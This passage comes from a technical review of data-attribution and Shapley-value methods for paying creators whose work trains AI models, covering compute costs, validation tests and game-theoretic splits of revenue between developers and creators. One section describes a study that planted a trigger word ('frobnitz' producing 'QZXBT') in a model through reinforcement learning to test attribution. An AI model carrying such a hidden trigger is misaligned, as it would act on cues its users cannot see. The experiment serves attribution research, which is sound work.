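Even 1,280 models are too many to train if each is large. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use 64 orders but replace the language model with a tiny text classifier that takes almost no time to train. They assume that sources rank roughly the same for both models, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. To adjust for size, they multiply every source's gain by the same factor. That factor cancels out when gains are converted to contribution weights, so it can't correct the weights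 if a large model learns different things from the data. Their tests compare the small model's valuations with its own performance, so they don't show whether the valuations hold for a large model.

### Removing pieces of music

*Computational Copyright* reports experiments on royalties for AI-generated music. It defines a training piece's influence as how much the likelihood of a generated piece changes when the model is retrained without that training piece. This is a leave-one-out score, not a Shapley value.

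One model was trained on 5,000 segments of piano music and another on 28,000 pieces. Retraining once for every piece was impractical, so the researchers estimated the contribution scores with TRAK and LoGra, two methods that use gradients from trained models. They then retrained on random subsets of the music and checked whether the estimates predicted how the models actually changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the average rank correlation was 0.30 to 0.35 for the first model and 0.37 to 0.41 for the second.

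That is clearly better than chance, but a weak basis for individual royalties. In earlier tests, the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points and could distinguish only a small portion of the scores from zero. The highest scores were the most reliable, so they suggested paying only for the top-ranked pieces.

Similarity predicted the effects of retraining much less well, with correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 for three automatic measures of how alike two pieces sound. Human listeners mostly agreed with these measures, so using human judgments instead would not solve the problem. A royalty based on resemblance would also pay nothing to the owners of the "hidden influencers" the researchers found, which are pieces that sound unlike the generated music but whose removal made the model noticeably less likely to produce it.

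The experiments confirm that leave-one-out scoring gives duplicated work little credit. One piano piece had a total score of 5.1, but after the researchers added a single copy of it, the original and the copy together scored about −0.1. Creators therefore don't gain by copying their own work, but someone else can wipe out their royalty by copying it. The researchers did manage to raise the ranking of a piece that had never been in the top 50 by copying into it one musical event, the basic unit of the model's notation, from an influential piece. The altered piece then reached the top 50 for 17 to 19 of the 178 generated pieces. Developers can also manipulate scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary post-training methods can reduce the credit that TRAK and LoGra assign to authors.

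Finally, the researchers simulated payouts for 500 generated pieces. When the payout for each one went only to its most influential training piece, the top 1% of training pieces received 60% of the money. When it was split equally among the 500 most influential training pieces, the top 1% received 2.6%. When higher-ranked pieces among those 500 got larger shares, the top 1% received 10.8%. The attribution scores were the same each time, so the choice of payment rule alone can greatly change how much creators earn.

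### Cheaper models for each coalition

Researchers can also reduce computing time by making each retraining faster. Lin and colleagues remove the least important parameters from a trained image model (pruning), then briefly train the smaller model on each coalition's pictures. For the 258 artists, this took 10.5 minutes per coalition, about 19 times faster than full retraining. For two other image collections, the method was 5 and 10 times faster. Because 258 artists form more than 10^77 coalitions, they still had to fit the Shapley values to a sample.

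The researchers tested these values by retraining models on random halves of the artists and checking whether the summed values of the artists in each half predicted the model's aesthetic score. The rank correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.04 for leave-one-out values. In a test with 50 celebrities, where models were scored on the demographic diversity of the faces they generated, the method's correlation was only 0.26.

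The 0.61 is encouraging for the contribution weights, but removing the top 40% of artists lowered the aesthetic score by only 1.86%. Here too the full model was Stable Diffusion with a small set of extra parameters, so much of the quality probably came from Stable Diffusion's earlier training. A fixed pool would still pay out in full even if removing artists changed the score this little.

*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a separate model, called an explainer, to predict the Shapley values of the training data. The explainer can then value new outputs in real time, without further retraining of the original model.

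Developers can reduce computation much further in preference training, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer can train one model per source and use those models to calculate every coalition's scores. With nine sources, this takes 9 training runs instead of 511.

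Their method relies on addition. If training were perfect, each source would change the relative log-probabilities of two answers by a fixed amount, whichever sources came before. The score of answer y to prompt x for coalition S is therefore

s_S(x, y) = log π₀(y | x) + Σ [ log π_i(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

where π₀ is the model before preference training, π_i is the model trained on source i alone, and the sum runs over the sources in S. The scores show which of several fixed answers the coalition's model would prefer, but they don't produce a model that can write new ones.

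Real training is imperfect, so Tamine and colleagues compared these scores with models they had actually trained on three, six and nine sources. Across four base models, the error was never more than twice the difference between two ordinary training runs with different random seeds. They also calculated Shapley values with three reward models (programs that grade answers). The results were broadly consistent, although two sources stood out under one of the reward models.

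The saving depends on defining a coalition's model as one trained on its sources in turn, with each stage starting from the last. If two sources are identical, perfect training in turn would push the model twice as far in the same direction as one copy would, while training on both at once, as a developer might normally do, would push it no further than one copy. The method could therefore misjudge duplicates, and handling duplicates is one of the main reasons to use the Shapley value.

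It also doesn't apply to pretraining, where models learn from most of the books, articles and web pages whose creators want to be paid. Wang and colleagues point to In-Run Data Shapley, which estimates contributions during the one training run the developer has to pay for anyway.

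## Estimates of contribution from a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called In-Run Data Shapley. It measures how much each text reduced the model's error while the model was training on it, rather than how the model would have turned out without a creator's texts.

### The Shapley value of one update

For each small adjustment of the parameters, called an update, the training program calculates a gradient for every text z in the batch. The gradient, g_z, is a list with one number per parameter. Each number shows how the model's loss (its prediction error) on that text would change if the parameter rose slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, then moves the parameters w in the direction that lowers the loss:

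w_(t+1) = w_t − η × Σ g_z

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

To score the texts, the developer chooses an evaluation text that the model doesn't train on. The coalitions are now subsets of the batch, and the utility of a subset S is the fall in the evaluation loss, ℓ, if the update had used only the texts in S:

v_t(S) = ℓ(w_t) − ℓ(w_t − η × Σ g_z)

A batch of 16 texts still has 65,536 subsets. Wang and colleagues avoid going through them with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Since each update is small, the slope alone is often close enough. The utility then becomes a simple sum in which every text adds the same amount, whichever texts are already in S. That amount is therefore the text's Shapley value for the update:

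φ_t(z) ≈ η × (g_val · g_z)

where g_val is the gradient for the evaluation text. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when learning from z moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with the evaluation text.

This first-order formula ignores overlap between texts. The second-order formula takes account of it by including the curvature:

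φ_t(z) ≈ η × (g_val · g_z) − (η²/2) × g_zᵀ H Σ g_j

H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the slopes of the evaluation loss change as the parameters change, and the sum runs over the whole batch. The extra term reduces a text's score when other texts in the batch move the parameters in the same direction.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, currently 0, and the evaluation loss is ½(w − 10)², which is 50 at w = 0. Two identical texts each have a gradient of −10, and the learning rate is 0.1. Either text alone would move w to 1 and reduce the loss by 9.5. Together they move it to 2 and reduce the loss by 18, so each has a Shapley value of 9. The first-order formula gives each text 10, and the second-order formula subtracts 1 from that to give the correct value of 9.

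By linearity, a text's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores for all the updates that used it. The scores of all the texts add up to the total fall in the evaluation loss, apart from approximation error. An owner's score is the sum of the scores of the owner's texts, so dividing a collection between two names doesn't change the owner's total unless the scheme resets negative scores to zero.

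The method is fast, but it does not evaluate a model trained without an owner's work from the start, because the parameters before each update already reflect what the model has learned from everyone's earlier texts. If owners A and B hold the same medical texts and the run uses all of A's first, A gets nearly all the credit, whereas the Shapley value would average over both orders. Randomly shuffling the texts would give A and B roughly equal credit, but this would not help where a developer saves some collections for the end of training.

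### GPT-2 and the Pile

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every text would take a lot of time and space. Wang and colleagues showed how to calculate the dot products without building the gradients. In an ordinary layer of the network, the gradient for one word-piece is the product of two short lists of numbers that are already calculated during training. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the product of two short dot products. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this takes about 3,800 multiplications instead of 2.4 million.

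The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, using a version of the Pile, a public collection of texts, with the copyrighted material removed. First-order scoring took about as long as normal training, and second-order scoring took about twice as long. The first-order formula generally estimated the change in loss from an update to within 10%, and the second-order formula to within 4%.

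About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model needed about 25% fewer updates to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence that the scores can identify unhelpful data. Some of the removed texts were low quality, but others may just have been unlike the evaluation texts.

In another test, the evaluation texts were training texts that GPT-4 had rewritten to varying degrees. The table shows the average rank of the original text among about 320,000 training texts. BM25 is a search formula that compares the words in two texts.

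| Evaluation text | In-Run Data Shapley, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Same topic only | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In the example for the last row, the original is a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting new musicians, and the evaluation text is a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Wang and colleagues conclude that creators should receive compensation even when an output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks support the idea that influence goes beyond copying. But about 140 other texts ranked above the Wikipedia passage, and the ranks don't show how much it contributed. A payment scheme needs the sizes of the scores, which are harder to check than their order.

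The scores also changed during training. General web pages helped the model on a mathematical evaluation text for the first few updates, probably by teaching it basic language. Their score then fell below zero and settled close to zero, while scientific papers from the arXiv repository accounted for a share of the contribution far larger than their share of the data. An author's weight can therefore depend on when during training the developer used the work.

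### The Adam optimizer

The formulas above assume SGD, but developers train nearly all modern language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter that usually has large gradients takes smaller steps relative to its gradients. The effect of a text therefore depends on earlier texts as well as on its own gradient.

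*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates based on SGD have a correlation of only about 0.11 with true contributions under Adam. But the experiment compares scores from an SGD run with scores from a separate Adam run, so it mainly shows that a text's value doesn't carry over from one training rule to another. Within a single Adam run, the SGD formula reached a correlation of 0.84.

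Shapley values estimated by retraining on random subsets under one rule had a correlation of 0.06 with those estimated under the other. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, because retraining-based scores are unstable even when the rule stays the same. Still, creators would have trouble accepting that their relative pay depends on which optimizer an engineer selected.

The correction replaces each text's gradient with the step that Adam would take. This step isn't a simple sum over texts, so Ding and colleagues approximate it with one. On GPT-2 small, training with the corrected scoring ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. Scores from the full formula correlated above 0.99 with the true contributions, and scores from the fast approximation correlated at 0.98 with those from the full formula. The latter correlation fell to 0.75 in the first ten updates, where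 the approximation is least reliable.

The researchers then trained an 82-million-parameter model on 10,000 lines of Wikipedia text and repeated the paraphrase test. Among about 1,000 training texts, the original ranked 69th on average for evaluation texts on the same topic, compared with 233rd under the SGD formula. In a separate test, they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of examples from the training data of a model that classifies film reviews. The model reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% after removing random examples and 85.6% after removing the highest-scoring ones.

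The test behind the correlation above 0.99 measured a text's effect on one Adam update in one run. It didn't measure the effect of training a new model without the text, much less the average effect over all coalitions. With the correction, the formula also adds to every text's score the gradients of earlier texts that Adam's running averages carry into the current update. This inherited part is the same for every text within one update, so it doesn't affect their ranking or the correlation. It would affect payments, because the current texts would get credit for what earlier texts did.

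Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use a stricter standard. They leave a text out of the update that used it, replay the rest of the run, and measure the final model's loss. This captures the text's effect on later learning, which In-Run Data Shapley ignores. Their method, AdamW-influence, estimates the result by following a small change through the later updates. Depending on the learning rate, its rank correlation with the replayed results was 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.28 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The version that assumed SGD reached 0.37 to 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.16 to 0.33 for Llama.

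The errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates still to come. This is a problem for pretraining, where a text from the first week may be followed by months of updates. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present software that can run several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters. But they checked accuracy only on models of at most 7 billion parameters and in very short runs, with 512 short training sequences in batches of 32, or 16 updates in all. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence reached a correlation of 0.845.

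Replaying a run also keeps the same starting parameters, order and other texts. The "true" score is therefore a leave-one-out score for one text in one particular run, and it doesn't measure the effect of removing all of one publisher's texts.

### Influence functions and the storage of gradients

Influence functions start from the finished model instead of following its training. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training text had slightly more weight:

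influence = g_queryᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_train

Influence functions use the gradients of the model's output and of the training text, so a developer can score outputs that customers request long after training. H is now the Hessian of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. But influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining, so even a perfect estimate would not be a Shapley value.

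The main computational burden is calculating and handling a gradient for every training text. Choe, Ahn and colleagues developed LoGra partly because people who provide data often go uncredited (*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, 2025). LoGra compresses the gradients with a projection, which turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one while roughly preserving dot products. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a dataset of a billion word-pieces, it was up to 6,500 times faster than more computationally demanding methods and used as little as a fifth of the memory.

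*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage further. It stores each table of compressed gradient numbers as one column and one row, whose product is often close to the full table. A 128 by 128 table then takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. LoRIF uses the saved space to keep larger tables, which improves the estimates.

One test of LoRIF used Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model is large even by the frontier standards of a few years ago, but the 3.8 million texts scored came from its supervised post-training, not its pretraining corpus, and each was cut to 512 tokens (word-pieces). The stored gradients took up 334 or 1,335 gibibytes, depending on the quality setting. Preparing them took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 chips, and scoring 1,000 outputs then took about 4 to 14 minutes.

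These figures allow a rough calculation for a full corpus. LoRIF stored about 92 to 368 kibibytes (KiB) per text. Suppose a developer pretrains a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, divided into pieces of 512, and storage and time grow in proportion:

| Quantity | Apertus post-training | Calculated for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 3.8 million | 29 billion |
| Stored gradients | 334 to 1,335 GiB | 2.8 to 11 petabytes |
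| Preparation | 372 to 400 chip-hours | about 3 million chip-hours |
| Scoring 1,000 outputs | 4 to 14 minutes | 20 to 75 days, unless divided among machines |

A large developer could afford several petabytes of storage. Building the index would cost more, because calculating a gradient for every text takes about as much computation as training on every text once. For a model that sees most of its corpus only once, building the index could take about as much computation as the original pretraining. That is still far less than retraining for thousands of coalitions, but the developer would have to repeat it for each new model. In-Run Data Shapley avoids this second pass by doing its calculations during training.

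### How researchers check the estimates

Researchers commonly check attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on random subsets of the data, then compute the rank correlation between the retrained models' actual results and the summed attribution scores of the items in each subset. The tests on the Post-Impressionist artists and the piano music were of this kind.

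Li and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training data and trained five GPT-2 models on each. LoRIF scored 0.34 at its best setting and 0.14 to 0.21 at settings that used fewer resources. LoGra scored 0.31, and EK-FAC, a much slower influence-function method, scored 0.39. In a smaller experiment with 1,024 texts, they removed 50 texts one at a time and retrained over 50 pairs of random starting points. LoRIF's correlation with the measured effects was 0.40. These results are similar to those of the earlier experiments on generated music, so scaling up has not made the estimates much more accurate.

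Training 500 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to test an attribution method is impractical, so researchers use the tail-patch test instead. They take the texts that the method ranks highest for an output, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much more likely the output becomes. On GPT-2, methods that did well on this test generally also did well on the linear datamodeling score. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF scored 0.26% to 0.39% on the tail-patch test, and LoGra scored 0.18%.

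The tail-patch test has a serious weakness as a basis for payments, because it shows that a text could teach the model to produce the output, but not that the text did so during training. A copy of a highly ranked article from a newspaper that the developer had never used would pass just as well.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, compare a version of the tail-patch test with retraining. Their method trains a model briefly towards and away from a generated text, then selects the training texts whose losses change most. Retraining without those texts made the model worse at predicting the output than retraining without the texts chosen by other methods. This supports the test, but they could retrain for only four outputs of a small model.

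BM25, which matches words, did surprisingly well in the same study. For encyclopedia text, its top-ranked training passage changed the output's likelihood by 159%, compared with 4% for the passage chosen by TrackStar, a gradient-based method. For literary style, Berdoz and colleagues' method usually did much better than BM25. A developer might therefore need different methods for facts and for style.

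Attribution methods also become less accurate when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document stated each fact, TRAK put the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents with the same format as the question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

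Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to a few important words whose signal disappears in the average over a whole document. Scoring only the highest-ranked words and changing the loss formula raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points. The fix is encouraging, but not all errors necessarily cancel out. Although random errors might shrink when a scheme averages over millions of outputs, a method that consistently overlooks short facts in long documents would underpay the same reporters every time.

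*DataDignity* (2026) tested attribution with invented encyclopedia articles and found it less reliable when users asked indirectly, added noise or set up a role-play than when they asked clean, direct questions. A trained scoring model ranked the right source in its top ten for 52.2% of questions, up from 37.3%. That could help an auditor who wants a list of candidates, but payments based on those lists would leave out the right source for nearly half the questions.

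Even accurate scores for single texts may not add up to an accurate score for their owner. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of document scores doesn't equal the effect of the group. It describes an experiment in which removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic language reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, presumably because the model could learn the same language from the rest. Similarly, a large publisher's thousands of articles might each have a small score, even though removing them all would make the model much worse.

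### Reinforcement learning

Most of these tests use human-written text and ordinary next-word training. Developers of frontier models add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The model is learning from text it wrote itself, so finding the most influential answer doesn't identify a creator to pay.

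*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution can complete even this first step. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first using a few ordinary training examples to start the habit, then giving extra reward to some early answers that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded answers and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect, which indicates that the rewarded answers were a real cause of the behaviour.

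The attribution methods seemed to find it, with more than four times the success of guessing, but they were mostly detecting which training steps had changed the model at all. Ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behaviour, worked about as well, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs.

Attribution to individual answers was unstable. A method ranked an answer containing the trigger above one without it 62% of the time on one set of generated answers, but 53% of the time on a new set from the same model, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gradients of the trigger word gave a consistent signal in all three runs, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is concentrated in a few words.

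Some methods are useful for improving training but not good enough for calculating payments. For instance, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter out some of the model's answers before it learns from them. A developer can accept many filtering errors if the model improves on average, but that improvement would not compensate a creator who lost income because of such an error.

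To reach human creators, attribution would have to continue back through the grader, the problems and the earlier model. Pretraining probably deserves part of the credit, because reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this dependence by training models to produce a target quotation with different probabilities before reinforcement learning begins. Such an experiment can show how much the starting point matters, but not how to divide the credit among the millions of texts that shaped it.

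Payments to the creators of pretraining texts depend heavily on how the developer credits the gain from reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining takes a model to 40% on a set of mathematics problems and reinforcement learning then takes it to 90%. If the scheme credits the pretraining texts with only the first 40 points, credit for the other 50 goes to the developer and the people who wrote the problems. If neither stage would have reached 90% without the other, a Shapley calculation would also give the pretraining texts part of those 50 points.

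### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models have generated. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an earlier one (the teacher). A novel in the teacher's training data might influence the stories the teacher generates and, through them, the student, even if the student's developer never had a copy of the novel.

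Scores calculated from the student alone can't recover this history, and *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) explains why. Two synthetic texts can be identical even if a model wrote one from an author's work and the other without it. The student, its training data and its behaviour are the same whichever text is used, so any method that examines only these must give the same answer, although the author deserves credit for only one of the texts. The developer therefore has to record each text's sources when generating it. The study examines such records for synthetic speech about the handover of care in Japan.

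Checking for similar images can't replace these records. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) tracked deliberately mislabelled images through distillation, starting with a teacher model that had memorised the wrong labels. The synthetic images looked nothing like the originals but produced similar responses in the teacher, and the student model could inherit some of the teacher's memory of the originals. A search of the synthetic data for similar-looking images would have missed the connection.

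*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) comes closer to tracing a full chain. It studies models that make predictions from tables and were trained on synthetic tasks of known origin. It links a model's behaviour to influential tasks and those tasks to the process that generated them, then checks the results by removing tasks and retraining. The design is sensible and developers could try it with text, but the chain in this study ends at a process for generating tables rather than at a human author.

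No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced human creators' contributions through synthetic text or reinforcement learning to the outputs of a frontier model.

A scheme could multiply the weights at each stage. If a synthetic textbook has a weight of 5% in the new model, and an author has a weight of 1% in the older model's writing of that textbook, the author would receive 0.05% of the new model's pool. This convention is workable, but it isn't the Shapley value for the whole chain. That would require estimating how both models would have turned out without the author, whose books may also be in the new model's training data. Multiplication would also combine the errors from each stage, and it would require cooperation from the older model's developer, which may be a competitor.

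### Evaluation questions chosen before training

In-Run Data Shapley compares each training text with the evaluation texts during training, so the developer has to choose the evaluation texts before training starts. The prompts that bring in money arrive after training. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them to approximate scores for new evaluation texts. This would require recalculating training gradients at each saved copy, so it gives up part of the method's computational advantage.

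A developer could instead use a sample of last year's prompts. Because of linearity, it could weight the scores for each kind of prompt by revenue after putting them on a common scale. However, the weights would reflect what customers wanted last year, so an author whose work made a new product possible might get almost nothing until the next model.

In-Run Data Shapley counts reductions in loss from the beginning of training, when the model can't yet form a sentence. Much of the total therefore comes from learning basic language, which nearly any large collection of text could teach. The abilities customers pay for may account for only a small part of the fall in loss. Counting only the later updates would give specialised work more weight, but someone would have to choose where to start counting, and that choice would move money from people who write general text to people who write specialised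 text.

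## Mathematical results on the developer's share and on very many creators

The methods that score texts during or after training do not determine the pool share, β. Game theory can give a value for β if the calculation includes the developer as one more player.

### The developer as a player

Wang and colleagues try this in a supplement to their paper. They use a permission structure, a device from cooperative game theory under which a coalition can produce something only if certain players agree. Nobody can train the model without the developer, so the utility of a coalition S becomes

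v*(S) = v(the owners in S) if S includes the developer, and 0 if it doesn't

The developer's share of revenue is its Shapley value in this game divided by the total utility, and β is the rest. Wang and colleagues don't work out any numbers, so the figures below are new calculations from their definition.

Take the earlier example, in which A and B hold the same medical texts, C holds case law, and the full model scores 90. When the developer joins, it turns the data of everyone already present into a model, so it adds the whole utility of those owners. It is equally likely to join first, second, third or last:

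| Owners already present | Utility the developer adds, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 50 |
| Two | 80 |
| Three | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 |

C adds 30 if it joins after the developer, which happens in half the orders, and nothing otherwise, so C gets 15. A adds 60 only if it joins after the developer and before B, which happens in one-sixth of the orders, so A gets 10, and so does B. The developer would keep 55 of the 90, or 61%, and β would be 39%.

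Adding the developer also changes the owners' weights from a third each to 43% for C (15 of the owners' 35) and 29% each for A and B. A and B lose share because an owner earns credit only by joining after the developer, and by then the other medical collection is more likely to have joined already. Wang and colleagues' payment formula uses β from the game with the developer but the owners' weights from the game without the developer, so each owner would get 11.67. C would therefore get 3.33 less than its Shapley value in the game with all four players.

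B's copy moves 10 points from the owners of medical texts to the developer without changing the model's quality. If B didn't exist, A would get 30 and the developer 45.

### The developer's share with many creators

In 1967, Shapley solved a similar problem, in which a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants own only their labour. The landlord joins at a random point, after some fraction of the peasants have arrived, and adds the crop they can grow. The landlord's value is therefore the average height of the production curve, which plots the crop against the number of workers.

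For AI, let x be the fraction of the creators' data that a coalition holds, and suppose that utility grows as x^a. The exponent a measures how much the amount of data matters. With very many small and similar owners, the fraction present when the developer joins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so

developer's share = ∫₀¹ x^a dx = 1 / (1 + a)

and β = a / (1 + a). These formulas apply Shapley's method to an assumed curve, and neither comes from his paper. The last column gives the creators' share under the alternative he calls pure competition, where each worker earns what the last worker adds.

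| a | Utility with half the data | Developer's share | Pool share β | Creators' share under pure competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 91% | 9% | 10% |

When a is small, removing most of the data would do the model little harm, so the developer gets nearly everything under either rule. For other curves, the rules can differ greatly. If a model were worthless with less than 80% of the data and perfect with more, the last creator would add nothing, so competition would pay creators nothing, but the Shapley value would give them 80%.

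*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in an experiment. The program classified pictures as dogs or fish by comparing each one with the most similar training pictures. The game included the data sellers and an "analyst", who supplied the computing and know-how. The analyst received the largest share. As more sellers joined, the analyst's value rose and the average seller's fell.

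The right value of a for a frontier model is hard to know, because it should describe revenue, not test scores. In the experiment on Post-Impressionist artists, removing the top 40% of them lowered the model's score by only 1.86%. A curve that fits this result has an a of about 0.04, which would make β about 4%. But customers can switch to a rival whose model is slightly better. If losing half the data cost a developer 90% of its revenue, a would be about 3.3 and β about 77%. The same small loss of quality could therefore justify a tiny pool or a very large one, depending on how customers react.

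### Is indispensability a fair reason for a share?

A developer earns its share through contributions such as the computing resources, algorithm design and engineering expertise that Wang and colleagues mention. Jia and colleagues point out that the analyst's value rises with the quality of the model, which rewards good work.

But the calculation doesn't measure any of that work. Shapley assumes that the landlord does no work, yet the landlord still gets the area under the curve because nobody can grow corn without the field. *Ownership and the Production Function* (Shapley and Shubik, 1967) covers a feudal system, a capitalist with landless peasants, small landowners and a village commune, which are different ways of owning the same field. A person is indispensable because of what they control, and whether that control deserves a reward is a separate question.

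It is also doubtful that any one developer is indispensable, since several companies train frontier models. Suppose that two developers could each do the whole job equally well. Only the first to join adds anything, and with two of them the first tends to join earlier, when less data is there. Their combined share is

2 / [(1 + a)(2 + a)]

When a is 1, two developers together get one third and five get one sixth, compared with one half for a single developer. When a is 0.1, two developers still get 87% and five get 80%, because a small part of the data is enough for a good model. Competition between developers therefore helps creators much less when data is abundant.

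A weaker substitute also reduces the developer's share. Suppose creators could take any collection of data to a non-profit laboratory that would earn half as much from it as the developer would. Because the Shapley value is linear, the developer's share halves, from 91% to 45% when a is 0.1. The developer gets credit only for what it would earn beyond the alternative. This seems a fairer basis for its share than a veto, but someone has to estimate how much the alternative would earn.

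### Chip suppliers, staff and public-domain data

If the developer is a player because no model could exist without it, the same argument applies to its engineers and the companies that make its chips. A commenter on the LessWrong post *worked examples of shapley values* raises a similar objection about factories. They want to count the construction workers who built the factory and the police who protect it, and expect the owner's share to shrink with each addition.

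In the AI game, the creators' share would also shrink as more separate, indispensable players were added. With m such players, each gets 1/(m + a) and the creators together get a/(m + a). If a is 0.1 and the chip supplier joins the developer as a second indispensable player, the two get 48% each and β falls from 9% to 5%. Counting the engineers as a third would lower β to 3%. A developer could raise its total share by splitting into a computing company and a research company, without changing the model.

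If all creators joined one organisation that could withhold everyone's data, the game would have two indispensable players, the developer and the organisation, and each would get half, whatever the value of a. With a at 0.1, creators would get 50% in total, compared with 9% in total if they took part individually with the same texts.

The mathematics therefore cannot determine who counts as a player. One practical rule is to pay suppliers and staff their market price first and use the game to divide only the remaining income. This is close to how companies treat them now, but it would turn revenue sharing into profit sharing, so a developer that spent more than it earned would owe creators nothing.

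In *AME*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) instead treat the training images, the base model, the builder's effort and the user's prompt as separate players. The builder's effort includes adjusting settings, combining models and picking the best result. In one test, a builder combined three image models to make a picture. An ordinary Shapley calculation gave the builder's effort 63% of the credit for that stage, and Shi and colleagues' adjusted version gave it 64%. The average rating from 100 volunteers was 62%.

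The agreement is striking, but Shi and colleagues chose the settings of their adjustments partly by comparing the results with human ratings. The volunteers also judged from sample pictures, so their answers show what people think is fair and can't confirm what caused the picture. The choice of a default base model also affects β. When a coalition lacks the base model, the calculation generally substitutes Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is free. The base model then earns credit mainly for what it adds to that alternative, much as the developer does when it has a non-profit competitor.

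Wang and colleagues measure utility from a public-domain baseline, so their β covers only what the copyright owners add. Suppose a model earns $100 million, a model trained on public-domain data alone would earn $60 million, and all the copyright owners act as one player. The developer keeps the $60 million and splits the extra $40 million equally with the owners, who get $20 million. Giving the owners half of the whole $100 million would pay them $50 million, which includes credit for public-domain works such as Shakespeare's plays.

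The public domain could also count as a player. If a model trained only on the owners' data would earn $80 million, the Shapley values are about $57 million for the developer, $27 million for the owners and $17 million for the public domain. Nobody could claim the public domain's share, though a government might put it into a fund for libraries or new work. Counting the public domain as a player gives the owners $7 million more, because the developer no longer gets all the credit for material that anyone may use.

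### The Shapley value with very many creators

Even with β settled, a frontier developer would have to calculate weights for perhaps millions of creators. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that under certain assumptions a short formula comes close to the exact value:

φ(i) ≈ n_i × c_i × H / (I × n̄)

Here I is the number of owners, n_i is the number of texts that owner i holds, n̄ is the average number per owner, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1).

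The factor c_i, called the first-order signal, measures how useful the owner's texts are compared with everyone else's. The analysis treats each text as a point in a space of features and defines a collection's mix as the average position of its texts. The signal is the rate at which utility would change if the overall mix began to move towards owner i's mix. If a model's training data has plenty of celebrity gossip and little medicine, a medical archive has a positive signal and another gossip site has a negative one. An owner whose mix matches the overall average has a signal of zero.

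The rest of the formula comes from averaging over coalitions. When k other owners are already in the coalition, owner i's texts make up roughly n_i/(k × n̄) of the collection, so adding them moves the mix by that fraction of the distance and changes utility by about c_i × n_i/(k × n̄). The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, and adding up the 1/k terms produces H. H grows very slowly, from about 7.5 for a thousand owners to 14.4 for a million.

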